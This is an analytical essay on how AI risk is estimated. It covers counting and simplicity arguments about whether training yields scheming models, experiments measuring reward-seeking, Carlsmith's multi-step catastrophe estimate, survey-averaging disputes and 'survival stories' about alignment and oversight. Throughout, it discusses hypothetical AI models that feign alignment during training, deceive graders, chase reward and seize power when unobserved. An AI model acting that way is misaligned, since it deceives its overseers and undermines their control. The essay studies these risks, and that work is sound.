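The missing premise is the principle of indifference, which assigns the same probability to every possible outcome unless there is a reason to favour some of them. Belrose and Pope (2024) identified this premise in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* and argued that it is false. People find it plausible because it works for coins and dice, but manufacturers make dice so that each face comes up equally often. A falling die can also have any orientation, and if it were equally likely to come to rest in each one, dice would often come to rest on a corner.

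The answer also depends on how the possibilities are divided, as it did for squares counted by side or by area. If a model is either a schemer or not, indifference gives scheming a probability of 1/2. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* discusses another kind of misaligned model, the reward-seeker, which wants high reward on the current episode and has no plans beyond it. If the three possibilities are schemers, reward-seekers and models with the intended goal, the probability of scheming falls to 1/3. Listing a thousand scheming goals separately brings it close to 1. But an intended goal such as "be helpful" could also be divided into a million slightly different and equally harmless versions, and the same method would then give odds of a thousand to one against scheming.

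A forum post from May 2026, *counting arguments in ai safety*, gives the general form of such arguments: we are drawing from a space with many more Xs than Ys, so without a strong reason to expect Ys we will probably get an X. The word "drawing" introduces the assumption that the outcome is picked as if at random. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares this to a creationist argument. Creationists count the possible sequences of a protein, note that only a tiny fraction of them work, and conclude that nothing could find a working one at random. The count may be right, but natural selection does not pick proteins at random from all the possible sequences.

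Some philosophers keep the principle of indifference but restrict it. Michael Huemer, for example, would apply it only to the variables that explain the others. Suppose a model had an all-purpose engine for achieving goals, directed by the contents of a separate "goal slot". The model's goal would then explain its behaviour, so one could argue for treating possible goals as equally likely without treating possible behaviours the same way. Carlsmith says that some analyses of scheming seem to assume this picture.

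Belrose and Pope reject the picture of an engine that could serve any goal. They argue that such an engine would have to keep information that is useless for its present goal, so training would tend to produce something more specialized. They also doubt that a goal written inside a system would tell us what the system does. In their example, a hospital's planning program asks a language model for many operation plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With a very large number of plans to choose from, the program would pick ones that fool the classifier, such as telling the staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. It would not start blackmailing the hospital's administrators into cancelling all surgery.

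Belrose and Pope therefore treat goals as descriptions of behaviour, and compare their opponents to the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Fodor argued that natural selection cannot make a frog aim at flies rather than at small black dots, because a frog that snaps at either catches the same flies. Belrose and Pope answer that evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in likely situations.

That reply works for frogs, but scheming concerns a situation that training may not have included, in which the model could seize power and get away with it. Someone who thinks goals are only patterns of behaviour can still ask what the model would do in that situation. If Belrose and Pope are right about goals, there is less reason to count possible goals, but the model's behaviour could be just as dangerous.

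### Why networks don't overfit

The most influential part of the essay is a parallel argument whose conclusion is known to be false. A network overfits when it does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. A network that does well on new examples must compute a fairly specific function, while an overfitting network can do almost anything on them. By this argument, there are "more" networks that overfit than networks that don't, so we should expect training to produce one that overfits.

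Belrose and Pope work this out for a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, and the training set had 992 problems. The number of functions that get all 992 right is about 10 to the power of 430 million. A function picked at random from these would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting each new problem right, so it would solve only about 5,000 of the nearly 100 million others, whereas the real network learned to add numbers it had not seen.

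Neural networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new examples, as an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed. They rewarded an image classifier for failing on examples outside its training set. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training data but got less than 53% of new examples right, where guessing would get 50%. Ordinary training of the same kind of network reached 98.5%. Fairly small changes to the internal numbers of the well-trained network would turn it into one of the bad ones. Ordinary training passed close to many of these bad networks and still ended at one that generalizes.

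Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains the network by adjusting its parameters a little at a time to reduce its errors. SGD does not draw uniformly from the functions that fit the data. The strict counting argument therefore fails, because it depends on a uniform draw and has no other premise to replace it.

One reader objected that engineers avoid overfitting only because people spent years developing methods to prevent it, and nobody has yet done the same for scheming. This objection has some force against the essay's title, since overfitting was still a problem even if people worked out how to prevent it. It is a weaker defense of the counting argument, which implies that wider networks should generalize worse because more functions are available to them. In practice, wider networks usually generalize better.

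### Weighting the count

Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth both replied in the comments on the essay, defending a corrected count. Hubinger was first author on *Risks from Learned Optimization*, the 2019 paper that introduced the modern idea of scheming. Other participants later explained the reply as a claim that functions or goals should not be counted equally. Simple ones get more weight because a short specification leaves more of the network's parameters free to take any value, so more networks match it. Hubinger added that the case for scheming would be weaker if networks did not generalize, because the count is not well defined without a bias towards simplicity or something like it.

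The addition problem shows why this reply works. A program that memorizes the training set has to store 992 answers of about 14 bits each, or about 14,000 bits in total. Suppose a program for addition takes 500 bits, and each extra bit halves a program's weight. Then the addition program has more than 2^13,000 times the combined weight of all programs that start with the memorized table. A simplicity-weighted count therefore predicts that the network will learn to add.

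A schemer wouldn't need the table, since it could add by the same 500-bit method as an honest model. It would therefore also do well on new examples of the same kind, so good results on them are evidence against memorizing but not against scheming.

The weights can also reverse the original conclusion. Suppose a thousand scheming goals take 20 bits each to describe, and one intended goal takes 8 bits. A plain count favours scheming by 1000 to 1. With weights, the scheming goals together get 1000 × 2^−20, or about 0.00095, and the intended goal gets 2^−8, or about 0.0039, which is a ratio of about 4 to 1 against scheming.

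One participant, who had praised the parallel with overfitting, asked what the counting still added to the argument. Counting tickets is enough in a lottery because each ticket has the same chance. But if a coin of unknown bias lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, one can be confident that the true bias is close to 0.6, even though almost all possible values are wrong. A defender answered that the number of possibilities still matters because one multiplies it by the probability of each. In the earlier example, 100,000 scheming goals of 20 bits each would bring the odds back to about 24 to 1 in favour of scheming.

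Another defender described the counting argument and the simplicity argument as two forms of the same argument. The specification "the goal is helpfulness" is longer than "the goal is" followed by whatever is in the next piece of memory. The second specification is shorter because it covers so many goals. The defender claimed that all of these goals fit the training, since a capable model with any goal could scheme and give the right answers.

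The ratio of 4 to 1 in the example came from the choice of which goals to list. If no description may be the beginning of another, the weights of all goals add up to at most 1. The intended goal has a weight of 1/256 and the thousand scheming goals together have less than 1/1000, so more than 99% of the weight is still unassigned. If nearly all of it goes to goals that would make a model scheme, the odds of scheming could be as high as 255 to 1. If most of it goes to goals that don't reach beyond the episode, or to harmless variants of helpfulness, the odds could be far below even.

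The participant who had asked about counting found this comment convincing enough to lower a "very grudging" +9 rating of Belrose and Pope's essay to +1. The two still disagreed about what the weighted count predicts. Defenders of the counting argument held that, under every reasonable measure, most goals that fit the training differ from what people want. The doubter replied that this reasoning would also rule out image classifiers and speech synthesis, and would make it surprising that language models trained mostly on English instructions follow instructions in other languages.

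### Who chooses the language?

The figures of 8 and 20 bits depend on the language used to describe goals. If the intended goal takes 10 bits instead of 8, the odds in the first version of the example are almost exactly even, and at 11 bits they are about 2 to 1 in favour of scheming. Leike and Hutter had already shown, in their work on reference machines, how much a simplicity prior can depend on the choice of language.

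The length of a goal's description in English is a poor guide to how simple the goal is for a network. "Helpfulness" is one word because people often need to talk about it, and a network with random starting values has no equivalent. After learning from a great deal of human writing, a network may be able to represent helpfulness compactly, but it may do the same for revenge or ambition. Belrose and Pope point out that if we choose the description language so that likely outcomes get short descriptions, "simple" just means "likely", and we can no longer use our intuitions about simplicity to judge which outcomes are likely.

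Nobody writes down the language for a real network. The network's design, its starting values, the data and the training method together determine which outcomes are easy to reach. Belrose and Pope think these factors favour honesty. Deep networks behave somewhat like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of strategic reasoning hard to implement. Networks also tend to learn functions that change gradually with their input, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape.

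Some of this depends on what we assume the model can already do. One defender of the counting argument granted that most policies are incapable of long-term deception, and that randomly initialized networks certainly are. But the question is about powerful AI, which by assumption can plan and understand its situation, so the need to learn these abilities no longer counts against the schemer alone. The schemer's remaining disadvantage is the extra computation that deception takes, because it has to keep track of both what is true and what it is pretending. Solomonoff's prior ignores running time, but a "speed prior" penalizes it. If doubling the computation carries the same penalty as one extra bit, a schemer that needs twice as much computation loses another factor of two in prior weight.

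Belrose and Pope concluded that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Their criticism of the counting argument does not support a figure that low. If an argument for scheming fails, we must estimate the probability from the other evidence, and their brief remarks on shallow networks and gradual functions cover only part of that evidence. Carlsmith still welcomed the criticism, and said that theoretical arguments about scheming had received far too little direct attention.

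### Measuring what training selects

Results from CoinRun, the game in which agents learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin, hint at what could replace the count. When researchers moved the coin in just a couple of per cent of the training episodes, agents learned to go for the coin. Astronomically many strange rules fit the altered training equally well, but the agents learned none of them. The defender of the count correctly replied that scheming was far beyond these agents. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) extended this kind of test to more than 100 training pipelines and over 250 environments that the agents had not met in training. It found that salient features affect how agents generalize, which could not be inferred from a list of goals that fit the data.

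Different motives can lead a language model to the same output, which makes them hard to tell apart. A model that wants to do the task and one that wants to please its grader, the person or program that assigns the reward, behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, 2026) therefore changed what the model believes. They trained it further on invented documents in which the grader rewards one kind of behaviour while users or developers want another, then measured how often the model behaved in each way.

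The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), applies this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often than earlier ones. This is direct evidence that training can shift a model towards one of several motives that all earn high reward, and it doesn't depend on counting those motives. However, the evidence comes from a single run and concerns reward-seeking rather than scheming. A model that seeks high reward now may still deceive people to get it, as Carlsmith noted, but it doesn't need a plan to gain power later.

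Why would one motive spread and not another? The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an equation from population genetics. During reinforcement learning the model makes several attempts at the same task, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. Let π be the share of attempts that show some behaviour, and g its advantage, meaning how far its rewards are above those of the alternatives, in standard deviations. If L is the logarithm of the odds π/(1 − π), then

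dL/dt ≈ 2κη · g · π(1 − π)

where κη is a constant for the training recipe. A behaviour that starts in 1% of attempts has π(1 − π) = 0.0099, against 0.25 for one that starts in half of them, so with the same advantage its log-odds at first grow about 25 times more slowly. The report's predictions used the model as it was before reinforcement learning and a constant fitted to a single run. The starting shares alone were a useful guide, but some behaviours became much more or less common during training, and adding g made the predictions more accurate.

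If a schemer and an honest model give the same answers in training, they get the same reward, so g in the equation is zero and the reward favours neither. How common scheming becomes depends on how common it was to begin with and whether it happens to occur alongside something that does earn reward. The number of possible scheming goals doesn't appear in the equation. Neither side of the counting dispute had emphasized these implications.

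*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) examines that second route. In a small simulated policy, the reward depended only on an action's quality, but the experimenters could vary the correlation between quality and a separate trait. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, although the reward stayed the same. When no action showed the trait at the start, it never appeared, however useful it might have been.

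In December 2026 Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research offered a more general account in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. They introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tested it on several models and training pipelines. One of its predictions is that more varied training, with the same amount of computing power, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

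Suppose that developers can run 100,000 training attempts. If they spread these evenly over ten environments, a trick that works in only one of them gets 10,000 attempts' worth of practice. With a thousand environments, it gets 100. A general strategy such as "work out what the grader wants" can gain from all 100,000 attempts in either case. A separate toy model, *Physics of RL*, leads to the same hypothesis, because reward-seeking in that model can start out very rare and still dominate by the end if the training is varied enough.

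These predictions assume that computing power stays fixed, but developers who add environments often add computing power too, which gives the model more practice at each local trick. They also assume that what the model learns about reward in one environment carries over to the others. A reader of the toy model made this condition explicit in a comment on *Physics of RL*, writing that reward-seeking wins if it transfers better than the local skills can be learned. Another comment there pointed out that arithmetic also transfers well and has nothing to do with seeking reward, so varied training could equally favour honest general skills.

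The framework of van der Weij and colleagues covers traits whose rates can be measured, so researchers must also have defined the trait and be able to recognize it in the model's behavior. This is fairly easy for a habit such as writing long answers, but much harder for scheming, because a schemer tries to look like a well-meaning model throughout training. Researchers would first need a test that makes the two behave differently, as the invented documents did for models that wanted to please their grader.

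## Probability of catastrophe as a product of steps

Scheming is one way in which training could go wrong. To estimate the risk of a catastrophe, a forecaster also has to ask whether people will build systems capable of causing one, whether they will deploy them, and whether anyone could stop the systems afterwards. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) assigned a probability to each such step and multiplied the probabilities. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, two years before his report on scheming. Later forecasters often borrowed the steps from the 2021 report, even when they changed the numbers.

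### Six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems with three properties. They beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could do with power over people. He calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware", and gives the probability that each of these premises will be true by 2070:

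1. It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems: 65%.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy: 40%.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in this way and together do more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
5. This will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity: 40%.
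6. That will be an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic loss in how good humanity's future could be: 95%.

Each number after the first is a conditional probability, the probability of that premise if all the earlier ones are true. If P(B | A) stands for the probability of B given A, then for any three events

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The chain rule says that the probability of any number of events all happening is the probability of the first, multiplied by the probability of each later event given that the earlier ones have happened. It does not assume that the events are independent. Carlsmith's six probabilities multiply to 0.051, or about 5%.

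The rule is mathematically sound, but the product is correct only if each probability takes the earlier premises into account. To estimate the fifth, someone has to imagine a world in which power-seeking AI has already done a trillion dollars' worth of damage, even though people had probably seen smaller accidents first, and then judge how likely humanity is to lose control altogether in that world. Someone who thinks about today's world instead will estimate a different probability, and readers can't tell from the notation which of the two a number represents.

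Carlsmith asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". With low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate was now above 10%, without giving new values for the six premises. Small increases in the premises are enough to double the product. Raising the first five to 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46% gives 10%. He also invited readers to use their own forecasts of AI progress. A reader who considers the first premise settled can replace its original 65% with 100%, which gives 7.9% if the other original values stay the same.

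### The multiple stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination, and put Trump's chances at 2%. A 50% chance of surviving each stage would give 1.6% overall. Trump won the nomination the following year. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky cited Silver's article as a clear example of a mistake he thought people should avoid in general.

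The blogger Jeff Kaufman quoted Yudkowsky's diagnosis in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). The first problem it lists is that people multiply absolute probabilities where they need conditional ones. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had imagined the later stages using his original beliefs about Trump, rather than the beliefs he would have after watching Trump win the earlier stages.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that a candidate's support is solid, in which case he has a 95% chance of surviving each of six stages. Otherwise his support is soft, and he has a 45% chance of surviving each stage. At the start, his overall chance of surviving any given stage is 50%, and multiplying six of these together gives 1.6%. But his actual chance of surviving all six is 0.1 × 0.95^6 + 0.9 × 0.45^6, or 8.1%. If he has survived five stages,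 his support is probably solid, and his chance of surviving the sixth is 86%, so a forecaster who still uses 50% is ignoring the evidence from the first five.

Some of the listed stages may also be unnecessary, because there is another way to reach the outcome. Another problem is that people are reluctant to give extreme probabilities. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates this with the betting odds on Trump's nomination in late March 2016, which were about 75%. They implied something like an 80% chance that he would win enough delegates and a 90% chance that he would then get through the convention. Both figures could have sounded overconfident to somebody who had read about how often people's 90% predictions fail. Yet a person who never goes above 80% for any stage can't give more than 11% to an event with ten stages, however likely it is.

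Several people objected to calling this a fallacy. One forum user coined the term "multiple stage fallacy fallacy" for the belief that the chain rule is false. Another complained that the name lets a critic dismiss an estimate without finding an error in it, because it conflates the claim that breaking an event into stages is wrong with the claim that a particular forecaster made mistakes in doing so.

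Carlsmith discussed this problem in his report. He agreed that people may find it hard to imagine updating on the earlier premises and that extra premises tend to lower the result, but pointed out that a forecast with few premises can hide how many things have to happen. As a check, he restated the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which gives 4.6%. He also restated it as a list of ways in which things could turn out fine. He did not think these versions did much to remove bias, since he was already used to thinking in six steps. They show that his numbers were consistent with each other, but the numbers could still all be too low.

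He also accepted that the 5% was a lower bound, because the conclusion can be true when some of the premises are false. For example, somebody might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. About 95% of the probability lies in branches where at least one of the six premises is false, and the product includes no risk from them. An average risk of only 2% in those branches would add nearly two points.

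### How many things have to go wrong?

Nate Soares of MIRI objected more fundamentally that the six-step form makes catastrophe look unlikely, because six things must all happen. He thinks the risk is disjunctive, meaning that any one of many things could cause catastrophe. In his view, catastrophe happens by default unless a number of things go right.

The choice of default has a large effect on the estimate of a cautious forecaster who gives every step a moderate probability. If catastrophe requires six things, each with a conditional probability of 65%, the risk is 7.5%. If survival requires six things with the same probabilities, the chance of survival is 7.5% and the risk is 92.5%.

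Disjunctive arguments can therefore mislead in the opposite direction, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* argues. If a project has ten independent ways to fail, each with a true probability of 1%, its chance of failing is 9.6%. Someone who assigns 5% to each because that sounds suitably small will arrive at 40%. One critic of six-step estimates similarly conceded that a survey built on Soares's picture would produce much higher numbers and would probably be an overestimate.

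Carlsmith's form is more flexible than this dispute suggests. An AI might come to seek power because it schemes, because it wants reward, or for reasons nobody has thought of, and a single probability for the third premise can cover all of these. An extra step also doesn't always make the conclusion less likely. AI could hardly disempower humanity without first doing a trillion dollars of damage, so the fourth premise only splits the route to the fifth in two. The objection is strongest against the second and third premises, which a catastrophe could most easily bypass.

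### From 18.7% to 1.6%

In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropy financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes for arguments that would change its views on AI. It put the probability of catastrophe at 15% if somebody built artificial general intelligence (AGI), and said a figure of 3% would make it change direction. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry by a health economist who posts as Froolow, arrived at 1.6%.

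Froolow asked 42 readers of AI risk forums for probabilities at each step. The survey assumed that AGI gets invented and added a step to exclude catastrophes that people cause on purpose. The average answers to the six questions were 97.2%, 72.8%, 62.5%, 85.1%, 57.0% and 87.2%, which multiply to 18.7%. When Froolow asked the same people directly for the overall risk, the average was 23.2%.

Froolow thought that multiplying averages ignored how uncertain people were about each step. He borrowed a remedy from a 2018 paper on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people see no signs of alien civilisations when so many ought to exist. A computer picked a survey answer at random for each of the six questions and multiplied the six answers together, repeating this 5,000 times.

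A single low answer pulls a product down, and high answers at other steps can't offset it because no step can exceed 100%. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% give about 1.3%. As a result, about half of the 5,000 products were below 3%, while about one in twenty was 50% or more. Froolow concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%. The arithmetic mean of the products was 9.65%, but Froolow's headline figure was the geometric mean of odds, 1.6%.

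To find the geometric mean of odds for n probabilities, one converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), takes the nth root of their product, and converts the result back to a probability. For 1% and 49%, the odds are 1/99 and 49/51. The square root of their product is about 0.099, which corresponds to a probability of 9%. The arithmetic mean of the two probabilities is 25%.

### Coins and bets

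A commenter tested the headline with an example in which a fair coin toss determines which of two biased coins is tossed next. One biased coin lands heads 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time, so the overall chance of heads is 50%. But the geometric mean of 99% and 1% is 9.9%, and it is the same for tails, so the two probabilities would add up to only about 20%.

Froolow replied that he had averaged odds rather than probabilities, which the essay's main text had not made clear. The odds in this example are 99 and 1/99, so their geometric mean is 1, which corresponds to the correct probability of 50%. Froolow corrected the wording, and the commenter accepted that this answered part of the objection.

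The rest of the argument still holds in an asymmetrical example. Suppose your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, and you consider the two equally likely. You may press a button that pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose. Your overall chance of winning is 25%, so pressing the button is worth 0.25 × $80 − 0.75 × $20 = $5. Someone who used the geometric mean of odds would put the chance at 9%, expect to lose about $11, and wrongly decide not to press the button.

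The arithmetic mean is right here because the overall probability of a disaster is the probability of each kind of world we might live in times the risk in that world, added up. Another reader used this to refute the headline figure of 1.6% from Froolow's own results, which gave a 7.6% chance of living in a world where the risk is above 35%. Such worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7%, to the overall risk, which is more than the headline figure.

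The geometric mean of odds is a legitimate way to combine forecasts from people with similar knowledge. Changing a forecast from 99% to 99.99% can affect it substantially, but barely changes an arithmetic mean. But the product of six answers from six different people is not a forecast that any of them made. The commenter with the coins suggested using the geometric mean to pool people's answers to each question, and the arithmetic mean for any remaining uncertainty.

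The order of averaging and multiplying also matters, and it explains much of the gap between 18.7% and 1.6%. Froolow used the geometric mean of odds for both figures. Averaging the answers to each question and then multiplying gives 18.7%, while multiplying first and then averaging gives 1.6%. The geometric mean of odds gives a lot of weight to values close to 0 or 1. It therefore raises the averages for single questions, where answers are often close to 1, and lowers the average of the six-answer products, which are often close to 0. With arithmetic means, the order made almost no difference in Froolow's data, giving 9.74% one way and 9.65% the other.

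The skew that Froolow found is real, but it doesn't lower the overall probability. When steps are independent, the arithmetic mean of the products equals the product of the arithmetic means, however uncertain each step is. Froolow agreed that the headline result depended on the choice of average, kept a weak preference for the geometric mean, and said that the essay's point had always been the distribution. The distribution matters for decisions because an average may not describe a typical case.

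### Whose answers get multiplied

The calculation also assumes that people's answers to different questions are independent. The computer picked the answer to each question separately, so a typical product combined one person's view of alignment with another's view of whether anyone could contain an AI. Froolow's essay described the method as "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters".

Suppose the probability of each of two steps is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. If the two probabilities are independent, their product is 1% a quarter of the time, 9% half the time and 81% a quarter of the time, with a mean of 25%. If they are always equal, the product is equally likely to be 1% or 81%, and the mean rises to 41%, even though the distribution for each step is the same in both cases.

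In the comments, Froolow also calculated what happens if each respondent's six answers stay together:

| | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Each answer from a randomly chosen person | 1.6% | 9.65% |
| Each person's own six answers | 2.3% | 17.3% |

Some respondents skipped questions, so the rows are not exactly comparable, but the bottom-right figure, which uses the same survey and the same six steps, is more than ten times the headline figure and slightly above the Future Fund's 15%. Froolow estimated that mixing people's answers had lowered the result by perhaps half, but did not think this invalidated it, given uncertainty of a factor of ten or more.

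Correlations between a respondent's answers may reflect temperament or facts that would affect several steps at once. If some respondents are simply optimistic and others pessimistic, shuffling the answers might remove a bias. But if AI systems turn out to be far more capable than people, they will probably be harder both to align and to contain. A respondent who expects this has a reason to give high answers to both questions, and drawing the answers at random discards that information.

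A few low answers also had a large influence. When a reader asked about outliers, Froolow reran the calculation without the lowest tenth of the answers, and the geometric mean rose to about 7%.

The distribution depends on another assumption, that differences between people correspond to differences between possible worlds. One commenter compared two respondents who both say 50%. The first believes that a literal coin toss in 2040 will decide humanity's fate. The second thinks alignment is either so easy that humanity has a 99% chance of survival or so hard that it has a 1% chance. The survey records the same number for both. We therefore can't infer from the spread of answers how likely we are to live in a low-risk world.

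Froolow's best defence of distributions is an example about house fires. Suppose the houses on a street have an average 10% chance of catching fire each year, but only because a bad electrician wired a few of them. Those few have a 50% chance, and the rest have about a 1% chance. An owner should find out who did the wiring before paying for expensive insurance. This is good advice, and it would also apply to AI if somebody could say what corresponds to the electrician. An owner who has to buy insurance today without knowing who did the wiring should still use the 10% figure.

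### Letting alignment come first

Froolow wrote a second essay about the structure of such models, which people had questioned less than the numbers. The steps in Carlsmith's model have no dates, so it estimates the probability that AI leads to a catastrophe without accounting for whether researchers find a reliable way to align it first.

In the new model, the outcome depends on which of three things happens first. AI may pass through Carlsmith's steps, researchers may solve alignment, or an unrelated disaster, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war, may strike. Froolow kept the probabilities of the steps at their averages and drew the dates from the survey. The risk from out-of-control AI was 9.8% with the old structure, and it fell to 6.7% when alignment or an unrelated disaster could come first.

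Median dates hide how widely the respondents' forecasts varied. The median respondent expected a catastrophe, if there was one, between 2054 and 2057, and a solution to alignment in 2060. In a model that uses only these medians, alignment is always solved a few years too late. But about a fifth of the respondents expected alignment to come first. In the new model, delaying AGI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk.

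The six-step model does omit the order of events, but the size of the correction is doubtful. Respondents who gave a low probability of disempowerment may already have assumed that a solution would arrive in time, in which case modelling a race between alignment and catastrophe counts that solution twice. The correction also treats alignment as a single discovery that reduces the risk to zero, a weakness Froolow acknowledged. It also draws dates from the pooled answers, which can break the link between one person's dates, just as the first essay did with probabilities. A late catastrophe date from someone who expects everything to happen late can then be paired with someone else's earlier alignment date.

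### Four ways to survive

An argument can also treat catastrophe as the default and ask what survival would require. A reader of another forum essay noticed that this can reverse the effect of uncertainty. Suppose humanity survives only if two things go right, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. Then the chance of survival is 9% or less in three-quarters of the combinations, so catastrophe is likely in most of them, although the average chance of survival is 25%. This happens only when survival requires everything to go right. If any one thing is enough, catastrophe requires all of them to fail, and survival is likely in most combinations, as Froolow found.

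The best-known list of this kind is of the second type. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, a philosophy paper of 2025, begin with the argument that AI will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity. They then describe four ways for this to turn out false:

- Technical plateau: scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
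- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: some systems would destroy humanity, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

Kate Vredenburgh, in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), welcomed the reversal, since debates about AI risk usually assume that humanity will survive and then look for what might go wrong. The mathematics is the same as Carlsmith's. If T, C, A and O stand for the success of the four stories in the order above, the probability of destruction is

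P(D) = P(not T) × P(not C | not T) × P(not A | not T, not C) × P(not O | not T, not C, not A)

If each of four stories has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the risk of catastrophe is 6.25%. If each has a 90% chance, the risk is about 66%.

Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that even someone with no information should put the risk above 6.25%. He divides oversight into a kind that uses AI to supervise AI and a kind that doesn't depend on aligned AI. He says the first kind works whenever alignment succeeds and never when it fails. He starts with a 50% chance that oversight succeeds and splits it evenly between the two kinds. Once alignment has failed, the first kind can't work, so only the second kind's 25% remains. Oversight then fails with a probability of 75%, and the risk becomes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.375%. Grossi calls this "roughly a 33% increase",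 but it is a 50% increase over 6.25%.

The step to 25% also contains a mistake. In 100 futures where both plateaus have failed, alignment succeeds in 50 and oversight succeeds in 50, and the even split assigns 25 of the oversight successes to each kind. Grossi adopts the original paper's definition, on which oversight of the second kind can exist only when alignment fails, so all 25 of its successes must fall among the 50 futures without alignment. It therefore succeeds in half of those futures, and the risk returns to 6.25%. Grossi's figure would be right if the 25 successes were spread evenly over all 100 futures, because a quarter of the futures without alignment would then have oversight of the second kind.

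Grossi's assumptions conflict in another way. If the first kind of oversight works whenever alignment does, it works in 50 futures, not 25. An even split would then mean that the second kind works in all 50 futures where alignment fails, so the risk would be zero. He later divides oversight into three kinds and gets 10.4%, but that figure has the same problem.

He may still be right that oversight would probably be harder after alignment has failed, because people would have lost what is probably the best tool for watching other AI, which is aligned AI. But this is a claim about technology, and deriving it by assigning probabilities from ignorance alone runs into the same problems as counting arguments. It belongs in the last factor of the formula, which is already the probability that oversight fails in a world without alignment. His suggestion that an attempted ban could backfire belongs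 there too, since a ban could reduce funding for safety research and leave people with outdated methods of control when somebody builds powerful AI anyway.

Grossi's argument about unknown stories is stronger. The paper suggests adding a fifth category for ways to survive that nobody has listed. Giving this category a 50% chance halves the risk to 3.1%. If it turns out to contain four separate stories, each with a 50% chance, the risk falls to 0.4%. Nobody knows how many unlisted stories there are, so Grossi doubts that anyone can give this category a sensible probability or even a range.

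Another philosopher, Leonard Dung, proposed adding a story in which there are many superhuman AIs and the aligned ones restrain the others. He inferred that the four-story method gives only an upper bound on the risk, since including any missing story would lower the estimate. In their replies to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accepted both points in principle but doubted that the overestimate was large. They compared their method to guessing whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons to stay away. The list is incomplete, but it would be odd if the friend stayed away for a reason that wasn't on it. However, that judgement relies on experience of friends missing parties, and nobody yet has comparable experience of civilisations surviving the arrival of superhuman AI.

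This upper bound and Carlsmith's lower bound don't form a range, because they cover different outcomes and time periods. Carlsmith's figure is for catastrophe from power-seeking AI before 2070, and it counts permanent disempowerment even if people stay alive. Cappelen and colleagues consider the destruction of humanity over thousands of years.

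## Growth equations in forecasts of fast AI progress

Froolow took the dates for Carlsmith's steps from a survey. Other forecasters write an equation for how fast AI improves and read the dates off the curve. The best-known equation of this kind comes from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 6*, the notes for an online reading group on the book, gives it as

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

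or dI/dt = O/R. Optimization power is the effort that goes into making a system smarter. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort, so the same amount of work brings less improvement when recalcitrance is high. Bostrom wanted to know how long the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would take. He called it slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days.

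Once a system does the research on itself, O grows with I. Suppose that O equals I in suitable units, and that I starts at 1. The result then depends on what happens to R:

| Recalcitrance | Equation | Intelligence after t years | After one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls: R = 1/I | dI/dt = I² | 1/(1 − t) | infinite |
| Constant: R = 1 | dI/dt = I | e^t | 2.7 |
| Rises: R = I | dI/dt = 1 | 1 + t | 2 |
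| Rises faster: R = I² | dI/dt = 1/I | √(1 + 2t) | 1.7 |

The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on the value assumed for recalcitrance, R, and the equation does not help in choosing that value. The only general way to find a system's recalcitrance is to divide the effort by the progress, so any history of progress fits the equation for some R, much as any behaviour maximizes some utility function.

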